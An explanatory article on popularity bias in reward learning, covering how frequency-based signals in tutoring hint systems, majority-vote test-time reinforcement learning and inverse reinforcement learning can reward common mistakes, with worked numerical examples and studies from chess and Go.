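# Popularity bias in reward learning from unlabelled human or model-generated data

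## What does it mean to learn a reward from how often people do something?

Popularity bias in reward learning is the error of valuing an action more highly than its quality warrants because it is common. It arises in systems that learn what to favour from unlabelled data, meaning records of what people or models did that don't show which steps or answers were correct. Such records are inexpensive and plentiful, and what most people do is often a fair guide to what works, but counts alone can't distinguish a common mistake from a common good move.

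Suppose a hundred students in a programming course arrive at the same half-finished program. Sixty make the same wrong edit, twenty make the right one, and twenty give up. Another student at the same point asks for a hint, and the tutoring software can use only these counts to choose one. If it suggests the most common edit, the hint will be wrong. A bigger class does not help if the proportions stay the same. With ten thousand students, six thousand would make the wrong edit and two thousand the right one, so the wrong hint would look even better supported.

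In *Autonomously Generating Hints by Inferring Problem Solving Policies*, Piech, Sahami and colleagues (2015) studied logs from Code.org's Hour of Code, where beginners steer a figure through a maze by stacking blocks of code. In one early puzzle, a common wrong program moves the figure forward twice, into a wall, before turning it left. Expert teachers would have the student delete one of the two moves. By far the most common next edit was to change the left turn into a right turn, which took students further from the solution.

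The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes a learner that observes a state and takes an action at each step. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and faces a new state. In the tutoring case, the state is the current program and an action is an edit. A designer might set the reward at 100 when the program solves the puzzle and at 0 otherwise. Almost every edit then has an immediate reward of 0, so the reward alone is not enough to distinguish useful edits from useless ones. They can be distinguished by the value of the states they lead to, where value is the total reward expected from a state onward. A program one edit short of the solution has a high value even though reaching it brought no reward. A policy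 is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as a complete table of hints for the puzzle.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores actions or texts, and use its scores for training or selection. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reward model for a language model as a neural network that takes an input text and an output text and returns a single number. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the language model as the policy. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. These marks are slow and expensive to collect, which makes it attractive to count what people already do instead.

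### Three places where frequency enters

Transition counts record how many people moved from one state to another, and they can be used to weight the possible next states when calculating a state's value. As Piech and colleagues describe it, Barnes and Stamper's hint system gives a correct program a reward of 100 and every other program 0, and it sets the probability of moving from one program to another to the share of past students who made that move. In the example of the hundred students, the program containing the wrong edit would get a weight of 0.6 and the program containing the right edit 0.2. Ideally, each weight would be the chance that a student ends up at that program after a particular hint. Those chances can't be estimated from logs of students who received no hints, so the system instead uses how often students made each move on their own.

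Frequency also affects any reward computed from the probability that a trained model assigns to a text. Li and colleagues derive such a reward. For a complete response, it equals the logarithm of the response's probability, multiplied by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They point out that a response which occurs often in the training data will therefore score higher. If a model has learned the hundred students' behaviour perfectly, and we set the constant to 1 and leave out the prompt term, the wrong edit scores log 0.6, about −0.5, and the right edit scores log 0.2, about −1.6. Li and colleagues present this reward as a strength, and their proof supports it on the premise that the training text comes from an expert who acts optimally, or nearly so, for the true reward. That premise fails in this example because sixty of the students share the same misconception.

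The third place is a vote among sampled answers, in which the most frequent answer to a question counts as correct. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a language model using this vote. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. If sixty of a hundred samples give 12 and twenty give 15, the sixty get the reward, even if the correct answer is 15. The most frequent answer is a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although no one has checked it, unlike a gold label, which is a reference answer or an expert judgement. Because all the samples come from one model, they tend to share its systematic errors.

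### What counts as a label

The word "unlabelled" covers more than one situation, and how badly counting can go wrong depends a good deal on which one applies. A record can have a label on each step, a label on the final outcome, or no labels.

Step labels are the most informative and the scarcest. For the Hour of Code study, seven computer science educators went through 225 student programs from an easy puzzle and 268 from a harder one and marked which program each student should move to next. Covering 90% of student submissions for the harder puzzle would have required annotating 7,127 different programs. Outcome labels take almost no human effort, since a computer can run the final program and check whether the figure reaches its goal.

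Outcome labels can be enough to reverse a ranking based on frequency. Suppose 60 students made the wrong edit and 20 made the right one, but only 6 of the 60 went on to solve the puzzle, compared with 18 of the 20. Among the students who solved it, the right edit is more common, by 18 to 6, even though nobody graded the edits.

Piech and colleagues measured how much it helps to count only students who eventually succeeded. Their most accurate algorithm, the Poisson Path, ignores transition counts and uses state counts, the number of people who passed through each program. It looks for a route to the solution through much-visited programs. When it counted only successful students, its suggestions agreed with the educators' on 95.9% of submissions for the easy puzzle and 84.6% for the harder one. When it counted everybody, agreement fell to 72.2% and 68.3%. The size of the drop on the easy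 puzzle is surprising because 97.8% of students passed it, so the filter can have removed only a few. One plausible reason is that failing students gather on rarely visited programs, where a few logs can determine the count.

Even the version that counted everybody needed a way to recognise a correct program, because its algorithm searches for a path that ends in one. Barnes and Stamper's reward of 100 for a right answer has the same requirement. Many methods called unlabelled use no labels on steps but do use one on the outcome. Piech and colleagues accurately describe their algorithms as suited to problems with no expert labels, but someone or something must still recognise success. In work on language models, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) calls its reward label-free, even though a program checks the sampled answers by running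 code and gives extra votes to those that pass. Plain majority voting has no such check, so it is fully unlabelled, as is a reward taken from the probability of a text that nobody has graded.

### Shared and idiosyncratic errors

Whether a count misleads depends more on whether people make the same mistake than on how many people are wrong. If the sixty mistaken students out of the hundred had instead made thirty different wrong edits, two students to each, the right edit would be the most common by a wide margin, with twenty students, even though the students were no better at programming. Idiosyncratic errors like these, each made by only one or two people, tend to cancel in an average or a vote. The sixty identical edits are a shared error, a mistake that many people, samples or prompts have in common, and collecting more data only gives a more precise estimate of it.

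In student logs, everyone who reaches a wrong program has made a mistake, so the transition counts out of that program come from students who probably share a misconception. Piech and colleagues had enough data to estimate the transitions accurately, but methods based on them still did worse than the Poisson Path. Earlier researchers had attributed the weakness of such methods to a lack of data. Piech and colleagues instead blame the reliance on groups "with systematic predispositions", and their results favour that explanation.

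For votes among a model's answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put the distinction into mathematics. They consider a question with two possible answers and a fixed model that gives the right one with probability ρ. An unlimited number of samples would elect whichever answer the model gives more often. If that answer is wrong, the question has what they call population-majority bias: B equals 1, and otherwise 0. A vote among a limited number of samples, m, can also differ from the unlimited vote by chance. They call the probability of this V, the finite-rollout variation, a rollout being one sampled response. The probability U that the vote gives the wrong answer is then

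U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

When B is 0, the vote is wrong only if chance overturns the model's usual answer, so U equals V. When B is 1, the vote is right only if chance overturns that answer, so U equals 1 − V. V shrinks quickly as the number of samples m grows, because it is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). If a model is right 60% of the time, the vote is wrong at most about 13% of the time with 101 samples and less than 0.01% of the time with 501. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is wrong at least about 87% of the time with 101 samples and more than 99.99% of the time with 501.

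No one can generally tell from the votes alone which of these two cases they are in. Wang and colleagues say so, and their own training method targets the effects of chance variation, not the bias. Their formula is exact only for two possible answers. With many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the vote, as the scattered edits show, so the vote may still pick the right answer when the model is usually wrong.

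All the samples for one question may share an error that the samples for other questions don't. Training combines the effects of many questions at once, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong label on a single question. An error is dangerous when it is also shared across questions. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes such an error in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model. Under majority-vote training, the model came to answer "1" to nearly every question, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions for which "1" was correct. This is an example of collapse, in which a model's answers become nearly uniform while its accuracy falls.

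### The names for the fault

The term "popularity bias" comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition. Some researchers mean that a system recommends popular items even more often than their popularity would justify. Others count any emphasis on popular items as bias, and still others apply the term to the lopsided data themselves. The survey also describes a "natural bias", in which some products sell more because they are better or cheaper, so recommending a bestseller can be sensible. Unlike a purchase, a program edit or a sum has a correct answer regardless of what most people do, so the definition used for reward learning measures how far the emphasis on popular actions exceeds what their quality justifies.

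Papers on language models seldom use the term "popularity bias", but they describe much the same fault in other words. Liao and colleagues use "spurious majority", and "false-popular mode collapse" when training entrenches it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses "false-positive supervision", and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a majority that reflects "a systematic but incorrect bias". The plainest name for the underlying event is a false majority, a case in which the most frequent answer is wrong. Popularity bias results when a learning system turns that majority into reward.

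"Typicality bias" is a somewhat different thing, because it occurs in data that people have graded. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use it for the tendency of human raters to favour familiar text. They model the reward that raters give as

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, π_ref is the probability that a language model without further tuning assigns to it, and ε is noise. A positive α means that more predictable text earns more at equal usefulness. To estimate it, *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, such that both answers in a pair had the same score for correctness, and asks how far predictability accounts for the difference in their scores for helpfulness. The estimate of α is 0.57 with one reference model and 0.65 with another, both well clear of zero.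 Equal correctness is not quite equal quality, though. Predictable text may also be clearer, and part of the effect could be raters rewarding clarity.

A related bias can occur when the rater is a language model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues on models that score their own writing above that of others. These models gave higher scores to any text they could easily predict, whoever had written it, and lists of such biases now include this as "familiarity bias".

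## When is the most common action also the best one?

To get value out of frequency, a learner has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people make good choices more often than bad ones, and that mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. In its standard form, a person takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)),

where r(a) is the reward of the action, the sum runs over every available action b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person takes the best action almost every time. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to the psychologist Luce, whose rule makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to its desirability. Roboticists call it the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality.

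Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) log P(a) + constant.

The constant is the same for every action, so we can infer only differences in reward from counts. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. At β = 1, the logarithms of these shares are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If we set the reward of C to 0, B has a reward of 1.10 and A has a reward of 1.79. At β = 2, the gaps would be half as large, but the order would stay the same. The reward that Li and colleagues compute from the probability of a text also has this form.

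The Boltzmann model only approximates how people choose actions, so it matters how far their behaviour can depart from it before a learner misidentifies the best action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses a learner that has unlimited data and inverts the Boltzmann model, while people behave in some other way. The learner is guaranteed to identify the optimal actions if and only if, in every state, people take the optimal actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. This condition allows any pattern of mistakes among the less common actions, but it is close to circular, because inverting the model finds the best action only where that action is already the most popular one.

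Inferring more than the top choice requires much stronger assumptions. Skalse and Abate show that β is the only part of the model that can be wrong without changing the full ranking of policies. In the example, B (1.10) looks better than a coin flip between A and C (0.90 on average). That comparison depends on the exponential form being right, even if A is certainly the best of the three.

### From single choices to sequences

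Most tasks take several steps, and inferring a reward from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) extended the choice model to whole sequences of decisions, so that the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Few people follow exactly the same long route, so the method describes each route by its features, such as the number of turns or collisions, and gives each feature a weight.

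*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes how the algorithm finds the weights. It starts with a guess, works out how someone with that reward would behave, and counts how often each feature would occur. It then compares these counts with the demonstrators' averages, raising the weights of features that are more common among the demonstrators and lowering the weights of those that are less common. It stops when the counts match the averages.

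Frequency therefore affects the learned reward through features instead of single actions, so common mistakes affect it too. If students in the maze walk into a wall on half of their attempts, the algorithm adjusts the weight on collisions until its simulated students do the same. If random routes hit the wall less often and no other feature explains the difference, the fitted weight will be positive, and the algorithm will reward hitting the wall. Pan and colleagues note that the method relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour but can't handle demonstrations that are far from optimal.

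### When people share a false belief

The hundred students from the programming course don't meet Skalse and Abate's condition, because their most common edit was wrong. The formula treats mistakes as random slips around the true reward, whereas a misconception changes what the students think each edit is worth. If they choose in proportion to the exponential of that believed value, inverting the formula recovers what they believe an edit is worth and treats it as the edit's true value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) review earlier work on systematic human biases and say that repeated suboptimal actions "throw off the inference" when a learner assumes noisy rationality.

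People also depart from the model in less obvious ways. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, with the option to take over at any time. Simulations of such supervisors often assume that they step in when the robot's current action is bad. In the recordings, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person stepped in, and people tended to take over after progress had stalled. Their corrections also scored worse than the actions a fully trained policy would have taken at the same points. The sample is small, and the researchers attribute the lower scores mostly to people using a different workable solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. The recordings are therefore poor evidence of shared error, but better evidence that people's actions can depend on the recent past, which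 a formula based only on the current options leaves out.

### When the right answer comes in several forms

A correct answer can be the most common one and still lose a count if people write it in different ways. Suppose 45% of people give the correct answer, split evenly among three equivalent forms, and 40% give the same wrong answer. If the learner counts each form separately, the wrong answer wins by 40% to 15%, and at β = 1 its inferred reward is 0.98 higher than that of any correct form. If the learner merges the three forms, the correct answer wins by 45% to 40%.

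Luce's rule has a related weakness, which Bobu and colleagues call its duplicates problem. If someone is indifferent between going left and going right around an obstacle, the rule gives each route a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the first, lowers the left route's probability to 25%, though the left route hasn't changed.

To see what people do, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with an obstacle between a start and a goal. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Based on the first result, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. Only 37 people saw the second grid, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, which is still above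 the prediction.

The same data show how far a split vote can distort an inferred reward. The left route drew 41% of choices and the right-hand routes averaged just under 20% each, so inverting the formula at β = 1 makes the left route worth about 0.7 more than a typical route on the right. Yet the participants who had only two routes to choose from were almost evenly divided, with a slight preference for the right.

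Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5% for the second grid, which is statistically compatible with the 41% observed. However, someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Treating ½ and 0.5 as the same answer is easy, but two programs can differ by only one block even though one works and the other doesn't. Grouping them together would give the faulty program some of the credit for the correct one.

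Counting single steps can mislead in the opposite direction, by favouring a step that leaves many ways to continue. Suppose step A leads to one route with a total reward of 1, while step B leads to ten routes, each with a total reward of 0. Under the sequence model at β = 1, the A route has a weight of e, about 2.72, and each B route has a weight of 1. About 21% of people then start with A and 79% with B. The best route is still the most common one, since only about 8% of people take each B route, but most people start with the worse step.

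Maximum causal entropy, the successor to Ziebart and colleagues' method, assumes that people value varied choices in addition to reward, so their most common action may not be the best one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate exclude it from their result about the most common action because people who behave this way may take suboptimal actions with high probability. A learner can allow for this effect if it fits whole routes, but not if it simply treats the most popular next step as the best.

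### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot work out people's biases and correct for them from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into actions and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, there is some planner that produces that policy from that reward.

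The sixty students who made the wrong edit may want to solve the puzzle but share a misconception. They might instead want to make exactly those edits and be perfectly good at getting what they want. They might want to avoid those edits and be perfectly bad at it, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation predicts the same edits. More records won't show which one is right, because the proof holds even when the learner knows the policy completely.

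Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once a program contains the policy, a few extra instructions turn it into "they want whatever they do". The sensible explanation has to describe both the real goal and the bias, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that don't come from the observations.

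Rewarding the most common action implicitly assumes that people want whatever they usually do. How serious a problem this is depends on the task. In a programming puzzle, the designer already knows the goal and can test for it, which rules out most strange explanations of people's behaviour. No comparable check exists when the aim is to find out what people prefer.

Even a nearly correct model of people's biases may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance of almost 1. A choice between two actions shows part of the reason.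 If one action is worth 0.01 more than the other and β is 1, people choose it 50.25% of the time. If the observed share is half a percentage point lower, at 49.75%, the inferred preference reverses.

These are worst cases, and the measure ignores the size of the rewards, so confusing two nearly equal actions counts as a complete error even if it loses almost no reward. Their result on discount rates is harder to dismiss. Models of sequences need a discount rate, which is how much less a person values a later reward than an immediate one. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. If the learner's rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. A wrong β, by contrast, does not affect the ranking.

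### What a vote can correct

The classic argument for counting votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It applies to voters who choose between two answers, are all equally likely to be right and make independent errors. As with Wang and colleagues' votes among a model's samples, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

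With more than two possible answers, the most common answer can be correct even when each voter is usually wrong, as long as the errors are scattered. Suppose each voter gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. Among 101 independent voters, the correct answer comes first more than 99.9% of the time. Now suppose each voter gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer still 30%, and the other wrong answers the remaining 30% between them. The correct answer then comes first only about one time in ten with 101 voters, and almost never with 1,001.

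Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested a case where the most common answer is also the correct one. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which GPT-2 couldn't have seen before. They then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each fact they didn't know. Each expert wrote paragraphs stating what they believed, and GPT-2 trained on all the paragraphs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their learned probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert.

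The experiment also shows that the voters are the experts rather than the individual samples. The researchers used 10 million training samples each time and changed only the number of experts who wrote them. Accuracy depended on having enough experts, because further paragraphs from the same expert repeat the same false beliefs. Repeated samples from one language model also repeat that model's false beliefs.

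Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Suppose each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where there is a popular misconception. A majority vote of 101 voters now gets almost all the misconception questions wrong and almost all the others right, for a total of about 75% instead of 98%. Adding voters can't raise that figure. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, is one attempt to overcome this limit.

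Frequency can also become informative when people who know more about a question are more likely to answer it. Lawyers comment on legal questions more often than others, so the most common answer to a legal question may come mainly from people who know the law. For the simplest case of two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that copies the mixture of their answers can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who contributes more on a question is also the better one on it. In their simulations, a model could reach high accuracy this way even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided that there were many experts and they spoke mostly about what they knew. This effect helps little with student logs, because everyone in the class has to attempt the same puzzle.

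### Chess players and Go players

Simulated experts make whatever errors their designer gives them, so evidence from real people is more informative. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They received no board, rules or ratings, though the records included the final result.

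The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model follows its learned probabilities. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the predicted probability that a human would play it. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability, which approximates a majority vote among the players in its training data.

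At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives the first model a rating of about 1450, which is still far above any player whose games it was trained on. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues prove that this must happen in their idealised setting, because a model that copies a mixture of players performs at the average of their levels, which can't exceed the level of the best player. For example, suppose every player finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes a blunder that no other player makes. A model that copies them faithfully also blunders half the time, while a model that always plays the most common move never does.

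The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that their mistakes come in different places. The most common move was still often not the best one. At the lowest temperature, the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Chess positions often have several good moves, so the match rate understates how well the model played, but a player can gain hundreds of rating points by choosing the most common moves even if those moves aren't optimal.

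The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' moves are less varied, which leaves fewer individual mistakes for a vote to cancel. They compared how widely players' moves were spread in common positions and found that the spread shrank as the rating limit rose. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. This explanation rests on a correlation across only three datasets. The other two models also stopped near 1500, so it may instead be that a small model playing without a board can't get much further.

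In one comparison of Go programs, the better imitator of human experts was the weaker player. Earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, started by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, skipped the human games and learned entirely from self-play. DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

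The two results are compatible. A majority vote among weak chess players can beat each of the voters because many of their blunders are individual. Expert Go players make fewer such blunders, and a network that predicts their moves well also learns the habits and blind spots they share. AlphaGo Zero learned from the result of each game, which the rules of Go determine, so it could find out whether even unusual moves had led to a win. Counts of human moves don't contain that information. Self-play could also generate unlimited new games, so comparing it with imitation doesn't isolate the effect of the shared habits.

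## How does value iteration over student records turn popularity into value?

A system that counts people's moves can often also find out whether those people eventually succeeded. The Hint Factory, a method for generating hints in tutoring software, uses both kinds of information. Barnes and Stamper (2008) developed it for logic proofs in *Toward Automatic Hint Generation for Logic Proof Tutoring Using Historical Student Data*, and other researchers later adapted it to programming, according to *A Survey of Automated Programming Hint Generation* (2019). It calculates a value for each state, or stage of a solution, by value iteration, which repeatedly updates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Student counts enter the calculation as probabilities. The papers define these probabilities differently, and the definition affects how much value a popular mistake gains.

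### From student attempts to hints

The data came from the Proofs Tutorial, a program that students in a university mathematics course used to practise proofs. One exercise gives them three premises: a → b ("if a, then b"), c → d, and ¬(a → d), where ¬ means "not". They must prove that b is true and c is false. Students type one line at a time, along with the rule that justifies it. If a line is wrong, the program shows a warning and deletes the line but keeps a record of it. Barnes and Stamper used 523 attempts from four autumn semesters, of which 381 reached the conclusion.

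The first step is to merge all the attempts into one graph. A state is the list of statements a student has derived so far, and an action is the rule the student applies next. If forty students derive the same statements in the same order, they all pass through the same state, and the graph records what each of them did next.

Next come the rewards. Reaching the conclusion earns 100, an incorrect state loses 10, and every action costs 1, so a single error costs as much as ten extra steps. The software then calculates the value of each state s:

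V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ P_a(s,s′) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that could come next. For each action a, the formula adds up the values of those states, weighted by their probabilities P_a(s,s′), and then takes the largest total. Barnes and Stamper set the discount factor γ to 1, so later rewards count in full.

If every step were certain to work, the goal would have a value of 100, a state one step away would have 99, and a state two steps away would have 98. The updates pass these values backwards through the graph until they stop changing.

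When a student asks for a hint, the software finds the student's state in the graph and picks the highest-value state that earlier students reached from it. The first hint names the statement to derive. Further requests reveal the rule, then the lines it applies to, and finally the complete step.

### What the probability stands for

Barnes and Stamper define P_a(s,s′) as the probability that action a takes state s to state s′. This is the usual definition in reinforcement learning, and it does not depend on how popular the action is. If entering a certain line always produces the same state, the probability is 1 whether five students or five hundred entered it. But a few lines later they write that the transition probabilities "reveal the frequency of taking a certain action in a certain state", which is a different quantity.

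In *Extending the Hint Factory*, Maniktala, Barnes and Chi (2020) define P_a(s,s′) as the proportion of observed solutions in state s that go to s′ by action a. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) adds that the original system used the formula to account for how often students moved between states, not for uncertainty in carrying out a step. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) also says the method uses observed frequencies as transition probabilities. Barnes co-wrote both the 2008 paper and the first of the 2020 papers, so this definition probably describes what the software did.

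When Piech and colleagues adapted the method to programming, they assumed that students would move as earlier students had, whatever the software suggested. The sum is then the same for every action, which leaves the maximum nothing to choose between. The formula becomes an average over what students usually do:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

A hypothetical example shows how much the definition matters. Of 100 students at the same half-finished program, 20 take the correct step to a program worth 90, 60 make an error that leads to a program worth 50, and 20 stop. For simplicity, the example leaves out the penalty for each step and gives stopping a value of 0.

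| Meaning of the probability | Correct step | Error | Value of the current program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that a step leads where it should (here 1) | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| The share of students who made the move | 0.2 × 90 = 18 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 30 |
| Students move as before, whatever the hint | No separate score | No separate score | 18 + 30 + 0 = 48 |

When the probability is a share of students, the error wins. In general, as long as both values are positive, it wins whenever

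P_error × V_error > P_correct × V_correct,

or, rearranged,

P_error / P_correct > V_correct / V_error.

The error ranks above the correct step if the factor by which it is more popular exceeds the factor by which the correct step is more valuable. Here the error is 3 times as popular, while the correct step is only 1.8 times as valuable. If 60 students still made the error, at least 34 would have to take the correct step for that step to rank higher.

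The closer the two values are, the smaller the difference in popularity needed to reverse their order. Suppose two valid steps in a proof lead to states worth 97 and 95. The ratio of their values is about 1.02, so the worse step ranks higher once it is just over 2% more common than the better one.

### How a popular mistake reaches the hint

The hint can differ from the action that scores highest in the formula. Barnes and Stamper choose the next state with the highest value, and *An Improved Data-Driven Hint Selection Algorithm for Probability Tutors* (Price, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) describes the selection rule in the same way. In the example, this rule compares 90 with 50 and ignores the shares, so it would recommend the correct step. A system that suggested the highest-scoring action from the formula would recommend the error.

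With Barnes and Stamper's rule, the damage appears one step earlier. The error gives the current program a value of 30, whereas the correct step alone would give it 18. If a student at the previous stage could move either to this program or to another one worth 25, the software would send the student to this one only because so many earlier students had made the same mistake there.

If students are assumed to move as before whatever the hint, the same selection rule again compares 90 with 50 and recommends the correct step. The error's popularity doesn't directly affect that choice, but both values depend on what earlier students did next. With a reward of 100 for a solution and no other rewards or penalties, the values are 90 because 18 of the 20 students who took the correct step went on to solve the puzzle, and 50 because 30 of the 60 who made the error still solved it.

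Now suppose the correct step leads to a program where the next move is difficult. Twelve of the 20 students make another common mistake there and never finish. The value of the correct step's program falls to 40, so the software recommends the error, which is still worth 50. A student given a second hint at the difficult move might have finished easily, but the records describe students who worked without hints. The value therefore measures how well earlier students did on their own from a program, which can be a poor guide to how well a student with help would do.

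### Long routes and lone students

When the probabilities are shares of students, they multiply along a route, so a long route of common steps can be worth more than a short route of less common ones. Suppose one state is five steps from the goal, and 80% of students take the next step at each stage. Another is three steps away, and 60% take each next step. With a reward of 100 for the goal and a penalty of 1 per action, the first state has a value of about 29 and the second about 20, if no other route from either state is worth more. The hint therefore leads to the longer route. If each step were certain to work, the values would be 95 and 97, and the hint would lead to the shorter route.

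Shares can also favour a rare route, because each share is a proportion of the students who reached a particular state. If only one student took a route, that student's next move has a share of 1 at every stage. A state on that route four steps from the goal has a value of 96. On a busier route where half of the students take the best step each time, a state the same distance from the goal has a value of only about 4. The calculation therefore gives a state a higher value when the students who reached it chose the same next step, even if only one student reached it.

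*Automatic Generation of Intelligent Tutoring Capabilities via Educational Data Mining* (Stamper, 2010) reports such cases in the logic data. States from a single student's error-free solution could have higher values than states on a more popular route where students had made many errors. At the start of the proof about a, b, c and d, the software recommended deriving ¬d → ¬c, which appeared in 93 of the 523 attempts, rather than ¬(¬a ∨ d), where ∨ means "or", which appeared in 334. The recommended statement only restates the premise c → d, and the proof doesn't need it, because ¬c follows directly from c → d and ¬d.

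Stamper's figures also show that the values depended on student behaviour. The state containing ¬d → ¬c had a value of 49.91, although the best state after it had a value of 96.00. If the move to that state had been certain and carried a penalty of 1, the earlier state's value would have been 95. The gap fits the definition based on shares of students, but it doesn't show which definition the software used. An average over students' usual moves could also produce it, and so could the definition in the 2008 paper, since students who apply the same rule can apply it to different statements or misapply it.

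A share based on one or two students is also a poor estimate of what others would do. *The Continuous Hint Factory* (2017) notes that the original method needs meaningful frequencies, which are often missing where students can write a solution in many ways.

### What the tutor could check

The logic tutor's logs had much better labels than most student logs. Each problem specified the conclusion students had to reach, and the tutor checked every line as they entered it. An instructor also spent about two hours checking the recorded statements by hand and found fewer than ten errors that the tutor had missed. Barnes and Stamper removed all error states from the graph before generating hints, so an invalid line could never become a hint, however many students had entered it.

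Errors still affected the values of valid states. Stamper found that the penalty of 10 was too high because it made the best route through the graph the one that avoided errors and gave too little weight to proof length. He recommended a smaller penalty and a review of the results with subject experts.

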